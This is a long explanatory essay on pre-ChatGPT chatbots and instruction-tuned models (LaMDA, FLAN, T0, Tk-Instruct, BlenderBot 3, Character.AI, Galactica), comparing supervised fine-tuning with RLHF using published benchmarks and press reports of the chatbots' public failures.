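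In one example, a user asked what LaMDA thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. Its draft reply included the plausible-sounding claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched twice for the two names together and found nothing to support the claim. The final reply left it out and instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture, with a link to a gallery's website.

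Fine-tuning the largest LaMDA model took 64 chips for 36 hours, less than 0.2% of the chip time used for pre-training. As with InstructGPT, the extra computing was no real obstacle.

### How well it worked

The researchers tested quality on the 1,477 short conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had put together for Meena. LaMDA wrote the next reply in each, and five crowdworkers rated it. To test safety, the researchers used 1,458 turns, kept out of the training data, from the conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. To test factual support, they used 784 turns from existing conversations on various topics.

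Groundedness is the percentage of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims known sources support. Informativeness counts supported replies as a share of all replies, so a chatbot can't do well on it by avoiding facts. All the results are percentages:

| Measure | Base model, 2 billion | Base model, 137 billion | LaMDA, 2 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
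| Specificity | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 29.2 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 62.3 |

Making the base model almost seventy times larger raised its safety score by only about three points, while fine-tuning the largest model added another seven. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected scale alone to do little for safety, since a model that learns to predict text from the internet also learns to predict the unsafe parts.

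The smallest LaMDA also beat the largest base model on every measure except groundedness, which resembles OpenAI's result with its smallest InstructGPT. The two tests measured different things, but LaMDA's result shows that fine-tuning could greatly improve on a base model without reinforcement learning. A strong base model still mattered after fine-tuning, as Christiano would expect. The largest LaMDA scored about ten points higher than the smallest on sensibleness and about twenty points higher on groundedness.

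Most of the gains came before the model learned to search. After training only for quality and safety, the largest model scored 92.8% for sensibleness, 94.6% for safety and 67.9% for groundedness. Search then added about five points to groundedness and twelve to informativeness. The researchers did not test reranking separately from fine-tuning on the 800,000 turns, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model writing better responses and how much from picking the best of several.

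LaMDA remained unreliable about facts. More than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims included one that known sources didn't support. When a claim went beyond common knowledge, LaMDA gave a link 65% of the time. In one sample conversation, it twice corrected a user who thought Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. The user then asked what Gagarin had collected in space, and LaMDA said he had brought back moon rocks.

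For comparison, the researchers asked crowdworkers to write replies to some of the same conversations. LaMDA came close to them on several measures and beat them on interestingness, but it was still far behind on safety and groundedness. It gave more supported information than crowdworkers without search tools, but much less than those with them. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the crowdworkers may be a weak standard, because they had little training and no particular reason to be interesting.

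LaMDA's safety score of 95.2% means that about 70 of the 1,458 replies were unsafe. The test used deliberate provocation, so the rate in ordinary use would probably have been lower, but a test of this size can't measure very rare failures. The researchers acknowledged that most of their participants found common problems and missed rarer ones. LaMDA's published results therefore neither confirm nor refute Oliver Habryka's view that companies needed RLHF to prevent rare failures.

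### Was it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT"?

Mustafa Suleyman worked at Google before he co-founded Inflection AI and later became head of Microsoft's AI division. In a podcast interview reported by Windows Central, he said that "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and that he had been frustrated when Google would not launch it. He had pushed for the launch, so he is not a neutral judge, but he had used the system when few outsiders could.

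The published tests support him as far as conversation goes. By early 2022, LaMDA could reply sensibly to short exchanges on almost any subject, and it did so without RLHF. However, people use ChatGPT largely for tasks such as drafting letters, summarizing documents and fixing code, and the main tests covered none of these. The test conversations inherited from Meena were mostly small talk about likes, hobbies and opinions. Adiwardana and colleagues had pointed out that these conversations left out basic arithmetic and factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. The conversations also had at most three turns, so they provide little evidence of whether LaMDA could stay coherent over a long exchange.

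The closest thing to a test of usefulness was an experiment in which LaMDA played two roles, teaching people about Mount Everest while pretending to be the mountain, and recommending music. A single greeting at the start of the conversation set up the Everest role, and a few lines of dialogue set up the music role. Crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA and with the base model in both roles, for 600 turns in total, and others judged whether each reply was correct and useful.

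When LaMDA played Mount Everest, raters found 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% of the base model's. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%. Both models mostly stayed in character, so prompting alone was enough to give a base model a role, but fine-tuning made it much more useful. Even in these narrow roles, which the researchers had picked, more than a third of LaMDA's replies were unhelpful. About 30% of its replies as Everest contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source, and about 7% of its music replies had a broken link.

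For broader tasks, the researchers provided only sample conversations, which they selected and did not score. In these, LaMDA handled a wide range of tasks with uneven results. It wrote a Python function to reverse text, but its next version could not work in Python, and its C++ version left out the function that was supposed to do the reversing. It told a short story in French and then retold it in German and English. Its recipe for key lime pie contained no lime juice. It added two large numbers correctly, but when a user asked how many of 184,624 apples would be left after giving away 18,371, it answered 164,292 (the right answer is 166,253). When the user reworded the question slightly, it answered six.

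Despite these failures, LaMDA's training method might still have produced a general assistant. Its raters rewarded replies for being sensible, specific and interesting, but not for doing what the user requested. OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to requests that customers had sent. Google could have collected similar ratings without changing the rest of its method. Because the two companies differed both in what they asked people to judge and in whether they used reinforcement learning, comparing LaMDA with ChatGPT can't separate the effects of these differences. Thoppilan and colleagues also did not run LaMDA against GPT-3 or InstructGPT on the same prompts.

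Google's emphasis on conversation was partly deliberate. On Google's research blog, *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022) described open-ended conversation as probably one of the hardest tasks for a language model. *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (Singh, 2026) reports an interview with Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division when the post appeared. Dean recalled that employees enjoyed chatting with an internal chatbot over lunch during the pandemic, but that Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful one could be for jobs like writing a note or summarizing a text. Mint's *Despite creating AI chatbot LMChat before OpenAI's ChatGPT, Jeff Dean says Google* identifies that chatbot as LMChat, so his account is evidence of Google's priorities, not of how well LaMDA performed.

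Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has given an explanation that supports Habryka's view. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said that Google's internal system had not had enough RLHF and still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent. This is a newspaper's paraphrase of remarks he made more than three years after ChatGPT's release, when the industry knew that RLHF had worked for OpenAI. Google also has an interest in how its second-place finish is explained. Even so, Pichai knew how the system behaved inside Google, and his account matches the gap that Thoppilan and colleagues measured between LaMDA and people on safety and factual support.

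A version of LaMDA reached the public in early 2023 in Bard, the chatbot Google launched in response to ChatGPT. Pichai called the model a "lightweight and efficient version of LaMDA", and Fortune (2023) reports that he compared it to a souped-up Civic in a race with more powerful cars. Bard drew criticism for its inaccuracies, but its reception is weak evidence of how the full LaMDA would have done a year earlier, because Bard used a smaller model than Google could have chosen and Google may have trained that model further after the 2022 paper.

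## FLAN and T0, trained to follow written instructions

Google also built FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) on LaMDA's base model and published it in September 2021. BigScience published a similar model, T0, a month later. Both teams instruction-tuned their models on datasets that other researchers had already released, so the two models show how well a group could train a model to follow instructions without OpenAI's data or its work on RLHF.

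### Turning a dataset into instructions

Researchers had built hundreds of datasets to train and test programs on particular language skills. One is natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each example in an inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label recording the right answer.

A template turns an example like this into an instruction. It consists of text with blanks for the premise and the hypothesis, and a word for each label. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), the T0 paper, contains one of the two templates below. Ouyang and colleagues used the other to test InstructGPT. The premise, in short, is that a maglev train system is technically ready for commercial use, and the hypothesis is that maglev is commercially used.

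| Source of the template | What the model reads | Possible answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 paper | If "the maglev system is technically ready for commercial use" is true, is it also true that "maglev is commercially used"? | yes, maybe, no | maybe |
| InstructGPT paper | Passage: The maglev system is technically ready for commercial use. Question: From this passage can one reasonably conclude that maglev is commercially used? | Yes, No | No |

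The right answer differs because a system that is ready for use may or may not be in use, and only the first template has a word for that case.

A program can fill in a template with each example in a dataset, so a researcher who writes ten templates gets many thousands of instructions with correct answers to train on. Templates can also reverse a task. If a dataset contains movie reviews labeled positive or negative, a researcher can write one template that has the model judge whether a review is positive and another that has it write a positive review.

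### FLAN

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, collected 62 public datasets, grouped them into twelve task types, and wrote ten templates for each dataset. They used at most 30,000 examples from each. For questions with a fixed set of answers, they listed the options after the question, because otherwise a model might split its probability among many ways of saying yes. Fine-tuning the 137-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips and used less than 2% as many training steps as pre-training.

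The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general or only to do the tasks it had practiced, so they removed a whole group of datasets from training and tested the model on that group. Before testing the model on inference, for example, they removed every inference dataset and the datasets on recognizing paraphrases, which seemed too similar. They trained a separate model for each group they tested, so FLAN is a set of models, each tested on a type of task it had not trained on.

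These were zero-shot tests, in which the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes a few worked examples. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates.

| Task and dataset | Base model, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
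|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ANLI, round 3) | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| Choosing the ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Judging whether a movie review is positive (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.6 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| French to English translation (WMT '14) | 7.2 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

Without solved examples in the prompt, the base model did about as well as chance on movie reviews, while FLAN was right more than 90% of the time, despite not having trained on any dataset of that type. With solved examples, the base model scored 92.3%. Instruction tuning therefore mostly made an existing ability available on request, as OpenAI said of its own training.

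FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Both counts use the template that worked best on a separate set of examples, which helps FLAN somewhat. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative, because GPT-3 also differs from FLAN in size and pre-training data. But the prompts differed in that comparison too, because the base model responded poorly to plain instructions and Wei and colleagues gave it the prompts written for GPT-3 instead.

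Instruction tuning didn't help with everything. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which ask the model to finish a sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues argue that a base model can already finish a sentence, so an instruction to do so adds little.

The FLAN researchers also tested whether the instructions mattered, or whether training on many tasks would have been enough. They trained one version on questions and answers without instructions, and another with only the name of the dataset before each question. When they tested these versions with ordinary instructions on four unseen types of task, the first averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Training on more datasets and more types of task also improved performance on unseen tasks, but writing more templates for the same dataset made almost no difference.

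Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved greatly on unseen tasks, while the three smallest got worse. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly forty training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions. If this were true of all language models, only the few organizations with very large base models could have used the method.

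### T0

Sanh and colleagues, however, got large gains from instruction training with a smaller model, T0. They built it from T5, a publicly available model with 11 billion parameters. T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole request and another writes the answer. GPT-3 and LaMDA instead process the request and answer as one continuous text. T5 was first trained to fill in words missing from a passage, then trained more briefly to predict the next word.

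BigScience asked the research community for templates. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The organizers encouraged variety and asked only that each template be understandable to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. For a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, one contributor wrote a template in which a site administrator asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge.

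The researchers kept four types of task out of training: deciding whether one statement follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses, and choosing the best way to complete a passage. They also excluded every dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. Unlike Google, they trained one main model and tested it on all four types.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets in these tests, though the largest GPT-3 has about sixteen times as many parameters. BigScience reported T0's median score over all its templates, while OpenAI had published GPT-3's score on a single prompt, so the comparison probably favored GPT-3. To test the effect of wording, Sanh and colleagues ran ten templates on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, using the dataset that contains the maglev example. OpenAI had reported 63.5% on this dataset. The same prompt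 now gave 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to guessing. T0 was less sensitive to wording than GPT-3 on this test, which matters for people who phrase requests in their own words.

The two datasets on which T0 lost were again about finishing sentences. On one of them, HellaSwag, removing the instruction raised T0's median score from 34% to 58%.

Sanh and colleagues' method improved even a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas Google's had not worked on small models. They suggested that T5's early training on filling in missing words might be a better foundation, and that their more varied templates might also have helped. Adding templates for the same dataset improved results in their experiments but not in Google's. Training T0 took 27 hours on a cluster of Google's chips, and they expected that dozens of organizations worldwide could repeat the work, with money the main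 barrier. They released the models and the templates.

### How far this was from a chatbot

T0's twelve types of task did not include conversation. BigScience also left out programming and languages other than English. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers counted whichever listed option T0 gave the highest probability as its choice. T0 did not have to write an answer, so a good score is little evidence of how well it writes.

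T0 was not ready for public use. Sanh and colleagues asked T0++, a version trained on more datasets, whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, and it answered yes to both. When asked to complete sentences about a person's job, it wrote "Architect" for a man and "Nanny" for a woman. The team had deliberately excluded datasets with harmful content from the fine-tuning, such as one built from a white supremacist forum, but this didn't teach the model to avoid false or prejudiced answers.

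OpenAI ran the most useful test of how well these datasets train an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on the data for T0++. FLAN had 1.2 million examples and T0++ had 96 million, so they used a random million of the T0++ examples to make the two comparable. For each model, they kept the version from training that their reward model scored highest on customers' requests. Labelers then compared these models' answers with those of GPT-3 models trained in other ways. Because every model started from the same GPT-3, differences in size and pre-training can't explain the results.

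Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained model 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model 79% of the time. After training on a million academic examples, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher on a seven-point quality scale than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prefix.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared several models with GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the example answers that their contractors had written. This is the supervised model that they used as a baseline:

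| Model | How often labelers preferred it to the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" described the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the baseline trained on written demonstrations, but the differences are large. The baseline beat the FLAN-trained model about as often as InstructGPT beat the baseline. By this measure, replacing academic examples with written demonstrations improved GPT-3 roughly as much as the RLHF that came afterward. The result gives some support to both Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, since supervised training worked much better with suitable examples and RLHF still added a good deal.

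The test favored OpenAI's data, because the baseline had trained on requests similar to those in the test. Still, the requests were things people wanted a language model to do, which is what matters for a chatbot.

### What people asked for

The mismatch between academic tasks and customers' requests explains much of the result. Academic researchers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and questions with a known answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that these made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers requested, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Typical requests included a story about a bear who befriends a seal and a list of five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career.

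Ouyang and colleagues' second reason was that academic datasets contain too little variety in their inputs. A thousand inference examples have different premises but the same kind of question. The researchers thought the best assistant would be trained on both academic tasks and users' requests.

OpenAI learned this partly because it had customers whose requests it could read. But a company didn't need many customers to collect suitable examples. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI began by asking contractors to invent some. Of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised model's training set, 11,295 came from contractors and 1,430 from customers. The contractors wrote fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions, because OpenAI turned some instructions into several prompts by attaching different solved examples. Google or Meta could have paid for a set like this without any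 research on RLHF, if someone there had thought it worth doing.

### More tasks in 2022

Researchers outside OpenAI mostly kept adding academic tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with help from 88 contributors. Its instructions defined each task in 57 words on average and added examples of good and bad answers, while a FLAN template was usually a single sentence.

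They used these tasks to train Tk-Instruct, another 11-billion-parameter model built from T5, and tested it on 119 English tasks that it had not seen. Each model received the definition of the task and two solved examples. The measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, out of 100:

| Model | Parameters | Score on unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
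| T5, before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |

Here a supervised model beat a model sixteen times larger that was trained with RLHF, though OpenAI's labelers had ranked the two kinds of model the other way around. When people compared the outputs with the reference answers, their judgments closely matched the automatic scores, so the automatic scoring doesn't explain the reversal.

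The two experiments are consistent if a model does best on the kind of instruction it was trained on. Tk-Instruct was trained on academic tasks in exactly this format, and InstructGPT on customers' requests. T0's result also fits this explanation. It barely improved on T5 in this test, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were too different in style from the ones T0 was trained on. Instruction tuning carried over to new tasks much better than to new styles of request, which is a serious limitation for a product whose users write however they like.

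Wang and colleagues also found that scores stopped improving after about 64 examples per task but kept rising as they added tasks, up to all 757 in their English training set. A model with 770 million parameters trained on all 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128, so more varied data could partly make up for a smaller model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledged a bias toward short answers, which most of the tasks called for, and more tasks of that kind would not have taught a model to write a story or a letter.

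In October 2022, Google researchers presented Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, the company's largest language model at the time. They also instruction-tuned T5. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists the result, Flan-T5, under November 2022, in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and with a license that lets anyone use it. Google had expanded the training data from FLAN's 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks, including those of T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and had added examples that spell out the reasoning behind an answer. Most of the new tasks still came from academic collections, and the catalog describes Flan-T5's purpose as research.

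By then, OpenAI's finding that academic tasks were a poor match for customers' requests had been public for more than half a year, so Google's researchers could have read it. *Self-Instruct* (2022) did have people judge instruction-tuned models on newly written instructions, but it came out in December, after ChatGPT's release.

### Who was first

The idea of training a model on written instructions predates both Google's FLAN and the InstructGPT work of OpenAI's RLHF team. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work from 2021 in which Mishra and others trained a 140-million-parameter model on instructions and solved examples. FLAN was about a thousand times larger. Google published it four months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, so it can't have been based on the published InstructGPT method.

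FLAN and T0 owed something to OpenAI's base models. Both teams compared their models with GPT-3. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 had suggested that a language model picks up many tasks as a side effect of learning to predict text, and Sanh and colleagues wanted to see whether training a model on the tasks directly would work better. Neither project depended on reward models or human rankings, so both probably would have happened without OpenAI's work on RLHF.

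OpenAI offered customers instruction-following models at least seven months before FLAN appeared, going by its January 2022 statement that InstructGPT models had been in beta testing on its API for more than a year. According to Ouyang and colleagues, those early versions were trained only on demonstrations, so OpenAI's first instruction-following product was a supervised model, like FLAN and T0.

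## BlenderBot 3 and other chatbots open to the public before ChatGPT

Few people outside research ever used LaMDA, FLAN or T0, but three other systems opened to the public in the four months before ChatGPT: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, a chatbot service from the start-up Character.AI in September, and Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing, in November. None became nearly as popular in those months as ChatGPT later did. People who think RLHF was decisive can attribute this to how companies trained these systems, but weak base models or narrow purposes could also explain it.

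### How BlenderBot 3 composed a reply

Meta built the largest version of BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, a base model the size of GPT-3 that it had released to researchers earlier in 2022. Using only supervised learning, Meta fine-tuned the model on about four million examples, almost all from existing public datasets (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

BlenderBot 3 produces each reply in several steps. One model carries out all of them except the web search itself, and a code in its input determines which step it performs. Suppose a parent who has mentioned a six-year-old daughter asks when people last walked on the moon. In this invented example, the steps would be:

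1. The model decides whether the question calls for a web search and whether its notes about the user would help.
2. It writes a search query, such as "last moon landing", and a search engine returns several documents.
3. It copies out a relevant passage, such as "Apollo 17 landed in December 1972". The researchers trained it to copy here because rewording gives a model more chances to make things up.
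4. It retrieves a note, such as "I have a six-year-old daughter".
5. It writes the reply, using the conversation, the passage and the note.

If the model needs neither a search nor a note, it picks something mentioned earlier and bases its reply on that. It also writes new notes during the conversation, for example turning a remark about the user's black cat into "I have a black cat".

LaMDA drafted a reply and then checked it, whereas BlenderBot 3 searched before writing. Searching first lets the facts shape the whole reply, but outdated or wrong search results can also end up in it. The largest BlenderBot 3 model did not rerank candidate replies, because generating several at a time would have slowed the live system.

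The main safeguards were outside the model. A classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and if either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject. For a few topics, such as self-harm and covid, it gave a prewritten message.

### Training on corrections

Users of the public demo could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could use a menu to mark the message as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or bad for some other reason. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it should have done better. Meta collected this feedback to train later versions, but the model did not change as people talked to it.

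The August version had already learned from similar feedback that crowdworkers gave in a controlled study. Each crowdworker chose one of two tasks, taken from a list of about a thousand, and asked a chatbot for help with it over several turns. They marked each reply as good or bad and commented on it. If a reply was bad, they said whether the search query, the search results or the final wording was at fault, and suggested something better.

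The researchers used this feedback to retrain BlenderBot 2, the previous version, in several ways. Crowdworkers then judged the replies of each retrained model:

| Feedback used to retrain BlenderBot 2 | Good replies |
|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Good or bad marks, used for reranking | 36.1% |
| Written comments | 37.0% |
| Good or bad marks, used with Director | 37.8% |
| Corrected final replies | 40.3% |
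| Corrections to whichever step went wrong | 42.0% |
| Corrections to steps, plus marks used with Director | 47.0% |

The Director method gives the language model a second output, a classifier trained on good and bad examples. The system combines the two outputs at every word, so it can choose another word over a likely one that leads toward a bad reply. Like RLHF, Director uses bad replies as examples of what to avoid, but without reinforcement learning. In its post announcing BlenderBot 3, Meta AI (2022) reported that Director did better than "reward-based learning" in its tests.

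The same post presented Director as part of BlenderBot 3, but Shuster and colleagues wrote that the released version used the corrections to individual steps and did not yet use Director. The public therefore tried a chatbot trained mostly to imitate good examples, without Director, which was Meta's nearest substitute for RLHF.

### Meta's tests

In the first test, crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each chatbot. A conversation had fifteen messages, eight of them from the bot, and the crowdworker judged each one on several yes-or-no questions before giving the whole conversation a rating:

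| Measure | BlenderBot 1 | BlenderBot 2 | BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | BlenderBot 3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.0% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 85.8% |
| Knowledgeable | 14.7% | 22.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Factually incorrect | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Engaging | 93.9% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Final rating | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.27 | 4.45 |

BlenderBot 3 brought up facts about twice as often as BlenderBot 2 and got fewer of them wrong, but people found it slightly less engaging. Its overall rating was only a little better than that of the original BlenderBot, which mostly avoided facts and kept up a pleasant conversation.

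The improvement was much larger when people wanted help with something. On the tasks from the feedback study, crowdworkers judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 33.2% for BlenderBot 2. OPT-175B, the model BlenderBot 3 was fine-tuned from, scored 43.0% when prompted with a few examples of each step.

Meta AI's announcement was in places more favorable to BlenderBot 3 than the paper was. It advertised a 31% improvement in overall rating over BlenderBot 2, which roughly matches the increase from 3.09 to 4.08 on these tasks, but the improvement in the short conversations was about 8%. The announcement also claimed a 47% reduction in factual errors, whereas the paper's figures show a reduction of about a third.

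The most useful comparison for the dispute over RLHF was with text-davinci-002, OpenAI's supervised model. Shuster and colleagues took 300 names from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022 and asked both systems for the latest news about each. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answer more up to date 82% of the time, as expected, because it could search the web and text-davinci-002 could not. They rated the two equally truthful and equally interesting, but chose text-davinci-002 as more sensible 57% of the time. Text-davinci-002 often just replied that it hadn't heard anything lately. BlenderBot 3 was therefore judged less sensible than another model trained without RLHF, even though the test was designed around BlenderBot 3's main advantage.

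The researchers also tested the model without its outside filters, using three automatic tools to flag unsafe replies. With harmless messages, at least one tool flagged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies, compared with 6.7% for OPT-175B prompted with examples. With messages written to provoke an unsafe reply, the rates were 27.8% for BlenderBot 3 and 30.0% for OPT-175B. The original BlenderBot did better, at 16.1%. These results support Oliver Habryka's argument that supervised training does little to control a chatbot under attack, at least for the kind of supervised training Meta used.

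### What happened when the public tried it

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Users had to agree that it was for research and entertainment, that it might make false or offensive statements, and that they would not deliberately provoke it.

By Sunday, the journalist Jeff Horwitz had posted screenshots of BlenderBot 3 repeating antisemitic stereotypes. In one, it said that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich" (Fortune, 2022). Horwitz wrote that this came from a new conversation in a fresh browser (The Media Leader, *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech*, 2022), so earlier messages had not prompted the remark.

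BlenderBot 3 told CNN that it was "alive" and "human", had an Asian wife and watched anime, as Thorbecke (2022) recounts in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*. It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* (2022) adds that it called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "creepy and manipulative". When the BBC asked about him, the bot said his company exploits people for money. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) notes that it may have picked up these opinions from its web searches.

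Journalists were looking for answers like these. The Conversation describes reporters around the world questioning the bot about Facebook as soon as it opened, so their stories don't show how often it misbehaved. Meta reported that before the launch coverage, users had flagged about fifteen of the larger model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. On 8 August, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, gave a rate of 0.11% for 260,000 messages, or nearly 300 messages. Only a quarter of participants had given any feedback, so the true rate may have been higher.

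About one reply in 900 was flagged, close to the hypothetical one in a thousand that a commenter had used to explain why RLHF might matter to companies. That was enough to cause days of bad headlines. Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" but kept the demo open, and Popular Science found it still available early in 2023. A large company could therefore open a supervised chatbot to the public and tolerate its failures, provided it presented the chatbot as research and had no product to protect.

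In January 2023 Yann LeCun said that BlenderBot had been boring "because it was made safe", and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that he blamed Meta for being too careful about content moderation. His complaint is compatible with the headlines, because a filter that changes the subject whenever it detects a possible problem will spoil many harmless conversations and still miss some offensive replies. Meta AI had acknowledged in its announcement that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off topic, and said it accepted less interesting conversations for the sake of safety.

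### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, after leaving Google over its reluctance to release their work. De Freitas had started the project that became LaMDA, and Shazeer had helped lead the development of the transformer. They opened a public beta of Character.AI in September 2022.

Character.AI offered many chatbots instead of one. Tiku (2022) reported in *'Chat' with Musk, Trump or Xi* that anyone who registered could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein, Donald Trump or Sherlock Holmes, or create their own character. Shazeer said he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form", a very different attitude from Meta's.

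Little is publicly known about how Character.AI trained its first model. Its founders knew LaMDA's methods well and may have reused them. If they did, Character.AI would be an example of a popular chatbot built without RLHF, but the resemblance between the two projects isn't enough to establish this.

Tiku reported that Character.AI had hundreds of thousands of user interactions in the first three weeks. That was impressive for a new company, but BlenderBot 3 had sent 260,000 messages within days of opening. Meta had a famous name, heavy press coverage and some advertising to attract users. Neither company's figure measures how many users came back. Character.AI became better known over the following months as users shared their conversations online, according to Know Your Meme.

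Character.AI's more striking usage figures date from after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights* reports more than 200 million visits a month, 16 million characters and about five million app users. ChatGPT's publicity probably raised these numbers, so they are weaker evidence of demand in the autumn of 2022 than they look.

### Galactica

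Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) built Galactica to be a new way of finding and using scientific knowledge, and it was not really a chatbot. They trained the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from 48 million scientific papers, and went through this collection more than four times.

Taylor and colleagues also mixed tasks into the pre-training data, whereas FLAN and T0 learned their tasks after pre-training. The tasks made up 0.3% of the text, and about three quarters of that concerned the properties of chemicals. Conversation accounted for five million tokens, or about one in 20,000. They did not fine-tune the model afterward, though they wrote that instruction tuning would probably be useful.

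Meta put a demo of Galactica online in mid-November 2022 and advertised that it could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to a VentureBeat article a year later. Users found that it wrote false and sometimes offensive text in the style of a scientific paper. Testers called the results "pseudo-science", according to Silicon Republic. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, but kept the models available to researchers.

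People at Meta disagree about why Galactica was withdrawn. Pineau told VentureBeat that they withdrew it to keep people from being misled into relying on it. LeCun said that the team made the decision itself, without interference from management, to protect its members' mental health from the backlash. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*, he also claimed that Galactica made things up less than ChatGPT did, and credited ChatGPT's advantage to two months of feedback from millions of users and cheap labor to label it. Feedback collected after the release can't explain why ChatGPT passed a million users in its first five days.

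### Why none of them matched ChatGPT

BlenderBot 3 best supports the view that chatbots before ChatGPT lacked better training. People tried it, but its replies were poor, and when Meta filtered them outside the model, the chatbot became duller without becoming reliable. Size was not obviously the problem either, since the largest version had nearly sixty times as many parameters as the smallest but was no more engaging and only slightly better liked.

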